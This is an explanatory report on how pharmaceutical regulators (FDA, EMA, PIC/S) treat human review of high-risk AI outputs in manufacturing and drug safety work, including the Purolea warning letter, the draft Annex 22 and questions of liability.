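# Human review of high-risk AI outputs in the pharmaceutical industry: its standing as a regulatory control and its limits against liability

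## AI outputs in drug companies and what a defensible control is

In the pharmaceutical industry, human review of AI outputs means that a qualified person examines an output and approves or rejects it before the company relies on it. Companies present this review to regulators as a control, meaning a step that stops errors before they reach a medicine, a patient or a regulatory file. Human review suits the industry because its rules already hold named people responsible for what they sign. The value of the review depends on how much harm a wrong output could do and on whether the reviewer has anything to check the output against.

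### Where AI outputs enter regulated work

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates and supervises medicines for the European Union, publishes a yearly overview of the AI uses that companies bring to it. EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists generative AI that drafts regulatory submissions and technical documents, or answers queries, as a use that spans every stage of a medicine's life. Manufacturing documents are an obvious candidate for AI drafting. A specification, for example, sets out the tests a product must pass and the limits for each, so one wrong limit in an AI draft can let through many batches of faulty product.

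AI also helps to rate deviations, which are departures from an approved procedure or limit during manufacturing. The rating decides how deeply the company investigates. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, described one such tool in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, November 2026). The tool read the incident description, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a risk rating and text for the corrective action. His client's quality team approved each rating. Months later, a periodic review showed that deviations from one site were always rated medium or low. That site did packaging, but the model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site. When a description contained none of the terms from its training data, such as "sterile", the model rated the event low or at most medium. Some of those deviations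 should have been rated high, but every rating had looked plausible to the people who approved it.

Companies must also collect and report suspected side effects, work that the industry calls pharmacovigilance. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which develops international guidance on drug safety, surveyed the AI used in this work in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025). It reports that some organisations have used AI to find duplicate reports since at least the 2010s, and that other tools code symptoms into standard terms or sort incoming reports for human attention. An algorithm can miss the signs of a serious case. One remedy CIOMS suggests is for people to review every case the algorithm has marked non-serious until they understand the fault.

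In clinical trials, AI can read images and analyse results. According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, AIM-NASH helps pathologists read liver biopsies, but they remain responsible for the final interpretation. EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) treats a model that analyses trial data as part of the trial's statistics. In a late-stage trial, the company therefore has to freeze and document the model before anyone unblinds the data.

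Companies use AI in regulatory submissions in two ways. They may submit data that a model helped to produce. The drug centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had experience with more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. Companies may also use a model to write the text. When AI drafts, edits or translates product information, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wants close human supervision, because language models can produce text that is plausible but wrong.

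### Who signs, and how an inspection works

GxP is the collective name for the good-practice rules on making, testing and monitoring medicines. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers production, and other codes cover trials and side-effect monitoring. The rules give companies considerable freedom to choose their tools, but require written procedures, trained staff and records that let an outsider reconstruct what happened.

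In the US, every manufacturer of finished drugs must have a quality unit with authority to approve or reject procedures, specifications and batches. FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) keeps this unit ultimately responsible for the quality of the final product when a manufacturer uses AI in production. In the EU, an individual known as the Qualified Person must certify, before a batch goes on sale, that the manufacturer made and tested it in line with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. The Qualified Person may rely on colleagues' work but must certify the batch personally.

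Inspectors check these arrangements on site. An FDA investigator who sees likely violations lists them on a Form 483 at the end of the visit, and the company normally replies within 15 business days. FDA then reviews the findings and the reply, and if it considers the violations significant, it can send a public warning letter calling for a plan of correction. The manufacturer Purolea received a warning letter that dealt with its use of AI. A company that still fails to correct the violations risks import restrictions, the withholding of product approvals, or a court action for seizure or an injunction. In the EU, inspectors from national authorities grade deficiencies as critical, major or other, and a manufacturer with serious deficiencies can lose its GMP certificate or its licence.

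Regulators first see many internal AI tools during an inspection. As FDA notes, companies generally do not submit their procedures for handling side-effect reports; they keep them and produce them on request. An inspector may find either of two kinds of human oversight. In human-in-the-loop review, a person examines an AI output and decides on it before it takes effect, as the quality team did with the deviation ratings. In human-on-the-loop oversight, the AI acts or returns results by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. An example would be a program that links duplicate side-effect reports overnight while a specialist monitors its error rate. A company can move from one to the other. CIOMS envisages extensive human review when a tool is new and lighter checks once it has performed well enough to justify them.

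Sign-off is only the recorded approval of an output by a named person, and it doesn't show that anyone checked the output. Bhandari's client had an approval for every rating, but none of them showed that the model had no information about packaging.

### Four meanings of "high risk"

Regulators agree that riskier uses of AI need stronger controls, but they do not measure risk in the same way. FDA's draft guidance contains the most worked-out method. A company begins by stating the question that the model will help to answer. It then describes the context of use, which is the exact role of the output and any other evidence that will bear on the question. From these it rates the model risk, a combination of two factors:

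- **Model influence:** how much the AI's evidence contributes relative to the other evidence.
- **Decision consequence:** how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be, taking account of both severity and probability.

The company rates the two independently, and model risk rises with either. It then plans, carries out and documents tests of the model in proportion to that risk, and finally judges whether the model is adequate for the use.

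FDA illustrates the rating with two hypothetical products. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed under inpatient monitoring for 24 hours after dosing. The sponsor now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can be sent home. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. A mistake could leave someone without treatment during a dangerous reaction, so the consequence is also high, which makes the model risk high. Drug B is an injectable in multidose vials, and an AI vision system checks the fill level of every vial. The consequence of a wrong volume is also high, but the manufacturer measures the volume in a sample from each batch as well, so the model's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

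In the vial example, a measurement independent of the AI lowered the risk. By the same reasoning, a reviewer lowers model risk by bringing in evidence that the model did not supply, such as a laboratory result or the original batch record. A reviewer who reads only the AI's output leaves the model's influence largely unchanged. Human review also doesn't change the decision consequence, because FDA wants companies to rate that without regard to how they use the model.

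FDA's drug centre still called the guidance a draft in June 2026, and no final version appears to have followed. Even a final version would contain recommendations, not binding rules. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the departures of commissioner Marty Makary and the agency's chief AI officer had left the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI, under an executive order.

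The EMA uses two labels instead of a scoring matrix. "High patient risk" applies when an error would affect the safety of people or animals, and "high regulatory impact" applies when the regulatory consequences are substantial, as with a model that affects the main endpoint of a late-stage trial. The agency first used "high risk" but changed the wording after the EU's AI Act gave that phrase a legal definition, according to RAPS's *EMA adopts reflection paper on AI/ML*. Under either label, a company must retest performance after any non-trivial change to the supporting software or hardware. The company is also responsible for showing that its models and data are fit for purpose, whether or not it built them.

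For manufacturing, the European Commission and PIC/S, a cooperation body of medicines inspectorates, have drafted an annex on AI to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guide. PIC/S's *Annex 22* defines a critical application as one with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Critical applications could use only models that stay fixed during use and return the same output for the same input. Generative AI would be limited to non-critical work, with a qualified person responsible for checking that its outputs suit their purpose. The annex is not yet in force. Pharmaceutical Online reported that it was still a consultation draft in early November 2026, after about 1,300 comments. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the EMA has been reassessing the ban on generative AI in critical uses.

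Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, "high-risk" is a legal category that brings duties on documentation, logging and human oversight. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a system can qualify if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU legislation listed in the Act's Annex I and needs third-party assessment. It can also qualify if Annex III lists its use. Annex I includes the laws on medical devices but not those on medicines, and Annex III covers fields such as biometrics, employment and education. A tool that drafts specifications or codes side-effect reports will usually match neither list, however much harm its errors could do.

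The industry federation EFPIA takes the same view of most AI in medicines research and development. It also argues that the Act exempts tools used solely for research and development. Its members have an interest in both arguments, but the one from the annexes applies more widely, since a research exemption would not cover a tool on a commercial production line. CIOMS is more careful about side-effect systems and expects companies to assess each one, with legal advice where appropriate. Some tools in a drug company clearly do qualify as high-risk, including those for recruiting staff. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed the high-risk duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

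### One deviation classifier under four schemes

The schemes differ in how they classify a tool like the one Bhandari described, which proposes a rating that a quality reviewer then approves. The classifications below are interpretations of the schemes' definitions, not rulings by any regulator.

| Scheme | What decides the matter | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| FDA model risk | Harm from an under-rated deviation, and the weight of the AI's rating against other evidence | High if reviewers rely on the AI's account; perhaps medium if they work from independent records |
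| EMA risk terms | Whether an error could affect patients or a regulatory decision | High patient risk where a missed deviation could make a product unsafe; regulatory impact usually lower |
| Draft Annex 22 (PIC/S) | Direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity | Critical on a cautious reading |
| EU AI Act | Whether the tool falls under Annex I or Annex III | Normally outside the high-risk category |

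The Annex 22 result has the greatest practical effect. The draft rules out a classifier that runs on a large language model if its use is critical, even with human review, whereas a qualified reviewer is the main condition for a non-critical use. A company therefore has a reason to argue that having a reviewer between the model and the product makes the model's impact indirect. The draft does not define "direct impact", so a company can make this argument, but it is not a strong one because the draft also has provisions for human operators who make decisions based on models within its scope. Evidently, having a reviewer does not make a critical use non-critical.

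A finding that the classifier is not high-risk under the AI Act affects only the duties under that Act and does not change the GMP rules. In the sense that matters for patients, an output is high-risk if an error in it could harm them, damage product quality or distort a regulatory decision. Rating a deviation too low can do all three.

### Defensible to an inspector, defensible in court

An inspector judges a company's quality system, including whether the company assessed the tool's risks, trained its reviewers, wrote down what they must check and acted when results drifted. A company can do well on these points despite a mistake. Bhandari's client found the fault through its own periodic review and then tightened its procedures, so that using the tool at a site outside its training data now requires a formal change and an assessment. An inspector might well accept this as a quality system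 working as it should, even though the reviewers had caught nothing when they approved individual outputs.

A court or prosecutor starts from an event, such as an injury or an unlawful shipment, and decides whether the company or someone in it is legally responsible. Careful review helps the defence when the case depends on proof of carelessness. It helps much less under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness or intent. In the US, the responsible corporate officer doctrine also allows a court to convict a manager who had the authority to prevent a drug-law violation, without proof that the manager knew of it.

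Suppose one of the packaging deviations rated too low had been a label mix-up, and a patient had taken the wrong strength as a result. The signed rating would help show an inspector that staff had followed the procedure. In court, the patient's lawyers could use the same signature to show that an employee had the deviation to review and accepted the low rating.

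## The case for human review as the minimum control

The argument that human review is the least a drug company must do has four premises:

1. The law gives certain decisions to people, and no rule lets software hold the duty.
2. Generative models produce outputs that vary too much for a company to test them exhaustively.
3. If nobody reviews an output, the company has nothing to show an inspector.
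4. Review fits the quality systems that companies already run.

If all four hold, a person should review every high-risk output before the company relies on it, whatever other controls the company has. They hold much better for some outputs than for others, and best for the documents that govern manufacturing, which are also the subject of FDA's best-known enforcement action on AI.

### FDA's letter to Purolea

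Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. US law holds these to the same requirements as other drugs. FDA inspected the plant in late October 2025. Most of FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026) concerns failures unrelated to AI. The investigator saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas, and a loading door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Purolea released finished products without testing them for microbes and did not adequately test its ingredients, some of which carried a risk of a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings. Its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

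The passage on AI has its own heading but no violation number. Purolea told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA's rules. The agents had written its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records, the templates that staff follow for every batch. Nobody had reviewed these documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with GMP. FDA cited that failure as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

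The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process consistently yields a product that meets its specification. The owner said she had not known about the requirement because her AI agent had never told her. Reviewing the AI's documents might not have revealed this gap, because a reader who does not already know what a procedure should contain can find every line accurate and still not notice that a requirement is missing.

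Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter, so FDA's demand applies only if the company resumes production and uses AI for GMP work. In that case, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The demand is wider than the violation, because paragraph (c) concerns procedures and specifications, whereas the demand would also cover an AI agent's advice on what the regulations require. The owner's error over process validation concerned those requirements. FDA also advised the company to have a qualified consultant audit the whole operation before it tried to resolve its compliance status with the agency, and asked how it would verify the products still on the market.

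This was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). The earlier ones concerned whether an AI system was itself a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026). Hubmayr, writing for the industry body ISPE in *What You’re Not Told by AI—and the Consequences*, calls this letter the first GMP warning letter to cite inappropriate use of AI in manufacturing. As of early December 2026, no later letter to a drug manufacturer appears to have cited the company's use of AI.

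One letter to one small company is weak evidence, and the facts were extreme. Purolea lacked basic hygiene and testing, and it did no review at all, so FDA did not have to decide how good a review must be. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), lawyer Kalie Richardson said that FDA seemed to object to the missing review, not to the use of AI for drafting. In her view, nobody at the company knew enough about GMP to see that the AI was wrong. She also noted that the agency had looked only at the tool's outputs, not its inputs. The letter offers little guidance to a company whose trained reviewers approve hundreds of AI drafts a month and miss a few errors. It also states only the agency's own position and is not a court ruling.

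### What 21 CFR 211.22 requires

The rule that FDA cited is part of the general GMP regulations for finished drugs. The government's online edition, eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals*, sets out the quality unit's duties in four paragraphs:

- **(a)** The unit approves or rejects ingredients, containers, in-process materials, packaging, labelling and finished drugs, including drugs that contractors make for the company. It also has authority to review production records, to make sure that there were no errors or that the company fully investigated any that occurred.
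- **(b)** The unit must have access to adequate laboratories for testing these materials.
- **(c)** The unit approves or rejects all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity.
- **(d)** The company must put the unit's responsibilities and procedures in writing, and the unit must follow them.

These paragraphs place the duty on a unit and never use the word "human", so in theory a company could claim that its unit now includes an AI agent. The neighbouring rules make that claim very hard to defend. Section 211.25 requires everyone engaged in manufacturing to have the education, training and experience for their assigned work, and it requires enough qualified people to perform and supervise that work. Section 211.68 groups computers with mechanical devices as equipment, which a company may use as long as it checks them. When FDA asked Purolea for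 an authorised human representative, it made explicit what the regulations already implied.

Paragraph (c) requires the unit to approve or reject documents and does not mention reviewing them, yet FDA cited Purolea under it for a failure to review. On that reading, approving a document without first reviewing it would not satisfy the rule. Section 211.100, which covers production and process control, is more explicit. *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (BioPharm International, 2026), by Gourav Pandey of the drugmaker Takeda and Svyatoslav Borshchenko of GxPilot, explains that the departments concerned must draft, review and approve these procedures, and that the quality unit must then review and approve them as well. These two reviews are therefore the legal minimum for a production procedure.

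Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug is legally adulterated if its manufacturing methods or controls do not conform to GMP, even when the drug itself is sound. Company officers can also face prosecution for adulteration.

The law is less clear about AI outputs that are neither procedures nor specifications. For the risk ratings proposed by the deviation tool described earlier, paragraph (a) calls for a full investigation of errors but doesn't require a person to approve each rating. Part 211 also covers only manufacturing, so it doesn't apply to a tool that codes side-effect reports. For outputs like these, a company has to justify its level of review by the risk, although the draft Annex 22 would require a qualified reviewer for some of them in the EU.

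### Outputs that vary too much to test

A drafting tool receives a different request each time and may answer the same request in different ways. A company can run it on a hundred past requests and count the errors to get some idea of how often it goes wrong, but the count can't show whether the cleaning procedure the tool drafted this morning matches the equipment at the site. In BioPharm International, Pandey and Borshchenko describe several faults of this kind. A specification can look polished although the model took it from the wrong source, a procedure can include a generic step that does not fit the site's validated settings, and a master production record can read well but leave out a required check.

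Asa Waldstein, founder of Apex Compliance, is more worried about invented content. He told NutraIngredients that companies should never rely on AI completely, and that human-in-the-loop oversight is essential when they use it in quality systems.

The regulations give this concern some legal force. Section 211.68(b), reproduced in eCFR's *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*, requires companies to check the input and output of their computer systems for accuracy. The extent and frequency of the checks depend on the system's complexity and reliability. A large language model is complex, and its reliability on a new kind of document is hard to establish, so the rule suggests that companies should check every AI-drafted manufacturing document.

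Still, AI tools should not be held to a standard of exhaustive testing. Manufacturers test conventional software on a sample of possible inputs, and a batch on a sample of its tablets, then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The same approach can work for an AI tool with only a few possible answers, such as one that rates deviations low, medium or high. A set of past deviations with known correct ratings will give a fair estimate of the tool's errors, provided the set covers every type of site that uses it. The packaging site in the earlier example shows what happens when a type of site is left out. Variation is therefore a good reason to review free text, but a weaker reason to review every output of a narrow classifier.

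Variation also makes the reviewer's work harder, because each draft is new and gaps in fluent prose are as hard for a human reader to spot as they are for a test to detect. Pandey and Borshchenko propose that staff assemble the approved source documents before the AI drafts anything, so that the reviewer can check the draft against an independent source.

### Evidence for the inspector

When investigators raised process validation, Purolea's owner could say only that the AI agent had not mentioned it. Waldstein told NutraIngredients that he expects the FDA and other auditors to scrutinise important AI-generated quality documents unless a person has worked through the reasoning and signed them. Staff should be able to defend what a document contains and why.

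The procedure that Pandey and Borshchenko recommend in BioPharm International would give a company that kind of evidence. The company first decides which drafting tasks AI may do and gathers the sources. A subject expert checks the draft against those sources and against the process as the site actually runs it, and the quality unit approves the document through normal document control. The company keeps the final version, the key sources, the reviewer's checks, any changes and the approval history. It may not need to keep every prompt. But if it stores reviews or approvals in the AI workspace and relies on them, it should decide in advance how Part 11, FDA's rules on electronic records, applies to that workspace.

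Without review, a company would have no such file for a newly drafted procedure, but it would have other records for some kinds of output. A tool that has rated 5,000 deviations can come with a validation report, a record of changes and monitoring data, and section 211.68(a) already requires written records of routine checks on equipment. An inspector could learn more from these records than from reviewers' signatures on the 5,000 ratings.

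### How well review fits existing systems

Human review is appealing largely because it adds little to what companies already do. DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) recounts how companies have adapted to the same GMP regulations since the 1970s as they moved from paper to computerised systems and now to AI. FDA did not need a special rule on AI to cite Purolea. Quality staff already know how to route a draft, record changes and file an approval.

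The existing international guideline on quality risk management, ICH Q9(R1), also lets companies match the effort and formality of a control to the risk. Pandey and Borshchenko give the example of an internal training outline, which may need a lighter check than a master production record. They point out in BioPharm International that the guideline does not let a company skip a legal requirement because it considers the risk low.

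Ordinarily, someone who knows the process writes a procedure and a colleague reviews it, so two informed people have thought about the content. When a model writes the draft, the reviewer may be the first person to think about it. The employee who typed the request can still sign as author, so the paperwork looks the same as before, and a company that keeps its old approval form can lose one of its two checks without noticing. Separate reviews by a subject expert and the quality unit would restore the second check, but only if both reviewers work from the sources.

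### The EMA–FDA principles

Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* that EMA and FDA also jointly issued ten principles on 14 January 2026. The principles apply to AI that generates or analyses evidence at any stage of a medicine's life, including manufacturing.

None of the ten principles in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) requires a person to review each output. The first, "Human-centric by design", calls only for AI to align with ethical and human-centric values. The second calls for validation, risk mitigation and oversight in proportion to the context of use and the model risk, two concepts that FDA's draft guidance also uses. A company could cite the second principle to justify reviewing every output of one tool and only a sample from another.

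The eighth principle, the most demanding of the ten about review, is that companies should assess the performance of the complete system, including the interactions between people and AI. A company that relies on reviewers to catch a model's mistakes would then need evidence that they do, and testing the model alone would not provide it. Under the ninth and tenth principles, companies should also monitor their tools on a schedule and tell users in plain language about a tool's performance and limitations. Reviewers need that information to know where to look for errors.

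The principles are not binding. According to McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, they are not formal industry guidance, though they signal that more guidance will come. A tool for drafting procedures, like Purolea's, also probably does not generate or analyse "evidence" in the sense the agencies intended. The case for reviewing every manufacturing document therefore rests on the older GMP rules.

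### Where equipment can replace one of two people

The best counter-example is in the same rules, which require one person to perform certain GMP steps and a second person to check them. These steps include adding ingredients to a batch, calculating its yield, and cleaning and maintaining equipment. Under section 211.68(c), automated equipment can do the work instead, provided the company controls the equipment as the rest of the section requires and one person still checks that it performed the operation properly.

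FDA added this paragraph in a 2008 final rule (Federal Register) and described it as consistent with its long-standing interpretation. After receiving comments, the agency reworded it to make clear that a person did not have to repeat every automated calculation by hand. According to R&D World, FDA had already accepted in the preamble to its 1978 GMP rules that a computerised system could replace one of the two people if the other verified that the system was working.

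When an automated system calculates a batch's yield, one person must confirm that the system worked properly but need not redo the arithmetic. Section 211.68(b) also lets the amount of checking vary with a system's reliability. US GMP therefore has no general rule that a person must re-examine everything a computer produces, and anyone who claims that every AI output needs individual human review has to explain why AI should be different.

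There is a good explanation for manufacturing documents. Paragraph (c) applies only to a short list of operations, which does not include approving procedures and specifications. The calculations on the list also have answers that a company can define beforehand. Whether a procedure suits a particular site is a matter of judgement that a calibration check cannot settle. The explanation is less convincing for a well-tested deviation classifier. A company could argue that the classifier resembles the automated systems that FDA has accepted for decades, but only by analogy, because the list does not include deviation ratings either. Even if the argument succeeded, one person would still have to check that the tool works.

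### Minimum and sufficient

US law requires, at a minimum, that a person review specifications, procedures and batch records. For other high-risk outputs, the argument supports only a weaker requirement that a named person be accountable for the tool. Reviewing each output is still the sensible default until the company has good evidence that a lighter check is safe.

Meeting the minimum may not be enough. Section 211.1 describes Part 211 as the minimum good practice, and FDA regularly faults companies that have a quality unit and written procedures. In August, FDA sent *Warning Letter 320-26-112* (2026), which does not mention AI, to K.C. Pharmaceuticals, a Californian maker of sterile over-the-counter products. The company had continued to release products in 2024 despite three failed media fills, trial runs that use a nutrient broth to show whether microbes can get in. It had also based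 complaint investigations on which client was involved rather than how serious the complaint was. FDA concluded from the company's inspection history that its quality unit could not fully exercise its authority, and told the company to give the unit the authority and resources it needed.

According to that letter, K.C. Pharmaceuticals sampled its filled containers for defects in filling, labelling and packaging, but the inspection had no category for particles or foreign matter. FDA found that this gave too little assurance against releasing contaminated products. Checking an AI draft only for style, format and completeness of headings has a similar weakness. The company can document that the review took place, but the review isn't designed to find a wrong limit or a missing test.

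FDA told Purolea that review was meant to ensure that documents were accurate and complied with GMP. A reviewer's signature does not correct a wrong limit in an approved specification. Purolea could have met FDA's demand on paper by appointing someone to approve everything its AI agents produced. If that person had known no more about GMP than the owner did, the company would still have shipped its drugs without process validation.

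## When testing the model can replace checking each output

US manufacturing rules establish who must approve a procedure or specification, but not how closely that person must look when the company has good evidence that its model works. The July 2025 draft of Annex 22, the planned AI annex to the EU's GMP guide, partly addresses this. A company that tests a model thoroughly could check fewer of its outputs, while one that tests less would have to train and monitor its reviewers and keep records of their work. The draft does not offer either option for generative AI in critical work.

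### The clauses on reviewers

The draft is six pages long and supplements Annex 11, the existing annex on computerised systems. Drapeau (2026) writes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that European and PIC/S inspectors wrote it, with FDA and the UK's medicines regulator as observers. In critical applications, the draft allows only fixed models with repeatable outputs.

The term "human-in-the-loop" has two meanings in the draft. In non-critical work it refers to the qualified staff responsible for a generative model's outputs, and in critical work to an operator who makes a decision with the model's output as one input. Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 cover that operator and apply only where the company has reduced its effort to test the model.

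Under clause 3.3, the company would have to include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use and approve that description before acceptance testing starts. It would also have to monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 would require the company to keep records. Depending on how critical the process is and how far the company has tested the model, the clause may also require it to review or test every output under a written procedure.

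Bhandari, in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a trade between testing the model and showing that people review its outputs consistently. Bhandari considers the second harder because most teams have much more practice at testing software. Drapeau writes that the less assurance a company has about the model, the more it needs about the reviewers.

A small site may have too few high-risk deviations on record to test a deviation classifier reliably. If its archive holds 60 past deviations and only four were high-risk, a classifier that misses half of all high-risk deviations would still get all four right about one time in sixteen. Instead of relying on such a test, the company could have a trained reviewer decide every rating, with the classifier's proposal as one input, and then monitor the reviewer.

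The draft doesn't define how much testing counts as reduced. It also doesn't waive the clauses on test data, acceptance criteria and test plans, so a company that relies on reviewers would still have to test the model to some extent. How much it can reduce testing depends on its own risk assessment and on whether an inspector accepts it.

### What replaces the check of each output

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 apply only if a company has cut back on testing. If it has not, a static model could accept or reject tablets without a person looking at each one. No clause states this outright, but it follows from the wording of these two, and the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* supports this reading, since it summarises the draft as providing for human review "when necessary".

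This route still requires much human work, most of it before the model goes live. An expert in the process is responsible for describing the inputs the model will receive, including rare ones, and for setting the acceptance criteria. Several experts may have to label the test data independently. Staff who have seen the test data should not help train the same model. If a company is too small to keep these roles separate, anyone who has seen the data should work in a pair with a colleague who has not.

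Clause 4.3, headed "No decrease", requires the acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces, so the company needs to know how well its people perform now. According to Drapeau, most organisations have never measured this.

Suppose human inspectors find 80% of defective tablets of every type in a trial with known defects, and a model finds 190 of 200, or 95%. The 95% confidence interval for the model's true rate starts at about 91%, so the model is clearly better than the inspectors overall. But only 20 tablets in the test set have a rare coating defect. The model finds 19 of them, which is also 95%, but with so few tablets the interval starts at about 76%, below the inspectors' 80%. Clause 5.2 requires each subgroup in the test data to be large enough for adequate statistical confidence, so the company would need to test more tablets with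 the coating defect or keep human inspectors checking for it.

In its comments on the draft, the industry body ISPE (2025) objected to the wording of clause 4.3 because AI may change a process so much that a direct comparison becomes impossible. The objection is fair. A camera might inspect every tablet where people had inspected only a sample, and it could find more defects in total even if it were slightly worse on each tablet. That is a reason to compare whole processes, but the company would still have to measure the human process.

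Under clause 8.2, the system should record during testing which features of the data contributed to each classification, and people should review those features as part of the company's approval of the test results. A heat map might show that an image model was reacting to a mark on the tray instead of a crack in the tablet. For the deviation classifier that misjudged a packaging site, a list of influential words would probably have shown how heavily the ratings depended on terms such as "sterile".

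Under clause 9.2, the company sets a confidence threshold and considers whether the model should return "undecided" when its score is very low. The draft does not specify who then decides, but Bhandari takes it to be a person. If a model inspected 200,000 tablets and marked 0.5% of them undecided, someone would have to examine 1,000. This is a much better use of a reviewer's time than examining all 200,000, but it works only if the model's score is low when the model is wrong. A model can give a high confidence score to an input unlike anything in its training data, so the company would also have to monitor the model's performance over time and whether inputs stay within the range it tested. Once the model is running, the company would have human-on-the-loop oversight.

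### Generative AI stays out even with a reviewer

The only reason PIC/S gives in the draft for excluding generative AI is that its output can vary, which is a weak reason on its own. A company could run a language model with fixed weights and settings that remove most of the randomness. The model would then give nearly the same answer to the same input each time, even when that answer was wrong. Those settings would not bring the model into scope, because the draft excludes large language models by name.

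Drapeau finds stronger reasons by applying the draft's other clauses to a language model from an outside vendor:

- **Test data:** the company cannot inspect what the vendor trained the model on, so it cannot show that its test cases were new to the model.
- **Explanations:** the model can give a plausible account of its answer, but that account is more generated text and may not reflect how the model reached the answer.
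- **Confidence:** the probability that the model assigns to its words does not measure whether they are true, so a confident error might never come back as "undecided".
- **Change control:** the vendor can alter the model on its own schedule, perhaps without the company noticing.

A reviewer solves none of these problems, because they all concern what the company can know about the model. A reviewer might still catch the resulting errors, so the exclusion is open to dispute. Drapeau argues that GMP has always depended on people whose judgement varies from day to day. Companies manage that variation with procedures, training, monitoring and named responsibility, and he thinks they could manage a person and a language model together in the same way. In his view, clauses 3.3 and 10.5 already contain the safeguard regulators are looking for.

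This is a reasonable proposal for the final text, but it goes too far as a reading of the current draft. Those clauses cover only models within the scope, and the scope has no exception for generative outputs that a person has reviewed. Drapeau also concedes that reviewers would have to catch failures that may not be visible in a finished document.

### Industry's objection and the revision

In comments dated 7 October 2025, the day the consultation closed, ISPE wanted companies to be allowed to use generative and adaptive models in critical applications after rigorous evaluation and with a risk-based justification. Its main complaint was that the draft sorts uses into critical and non-critical, while the international guideline on quality risk management treats risk as a matter of degree. It also objected that the draft bases this division on "direct impact" without defining the phrase.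 ISPE suggested a graduated scheme such as FDA's.

The criticism of the two categories is persuasive, but ISPE's suggestions for evaluating generative models are less so. They include relevance, coherence and the Brier score, which compares a model's stated probabilities with actual outcomes. A draft specification can be relevant and coherent and still contain a wrong limit. The Brier score requires predictions that someone can later mark right or wrong, so it suits a classifier better than a drafting tool.

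ISPE also called clause 10.5 too prescriptive and warned that reviewing every output could discourage companies from using machine learning. It preferred automated monitoring that alerts experts when something looks abnormal. But the clause says only that reduced testing "may imply" a review of every output, depending on the risk. ISPE's proposed replacement is close to the draft, since it would still require records and tie the level of review to the criticality of the process and the testing of the model.

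At a meeting in February, industry associations again asked regulators to allow generative AI in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework (EMA, 2026). Regulators took no position. By May, the drafters were openly considering a change. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's working group of GMP inspectors, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters had to decide whether to stop sorting models by type and look instead at their impact on products and patients and at how companies could reduce the risk.

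EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open first day and a closed second day for the drafters. It focused on guardrails, meaning technical measures that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. EMA evidently did not regard the value of a reviewer as settled. In questions published in its *Good manufacturing practice*, it asked experts what human-in-the-loop oversight a company would still need once guardrails were in place, and whether that oversight would be sufficient for accuracy, traceability and accountability. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

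The answers call for some caution. According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), industry had asked for the exclusion to be removed, and speakers from industry associations were to lead all six topics, including human oversight. However, EMA also invited academics and other regulators, and asked the speakers to set out where experts disagreed.

In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the exclusion of generative AI remains the published position but is not yet binding.

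If the final text does allow generative AI in critical applications, companies may need more human review. They would struggle to complete the draft's tests for the reasons Drapeau gives, and by the reasoning of clause 10.5, a company may have to check every output of a model it cannot fully test.

### Oversight of side-effect monitoring

Annex 22 covers only manufacturing. For side-effect monitoring, EMA plans question-and-answer guidance, with a public consultation in spring 2027. According to the June minutes, regulators and companies surveyed on its scope ranked human oversight as the most critical topic. Until that guidance arrives, the most detailed text is the December 2025 CIOMS report. It is not binding, but EMA considers it an important foundation for future regulatory guidance.

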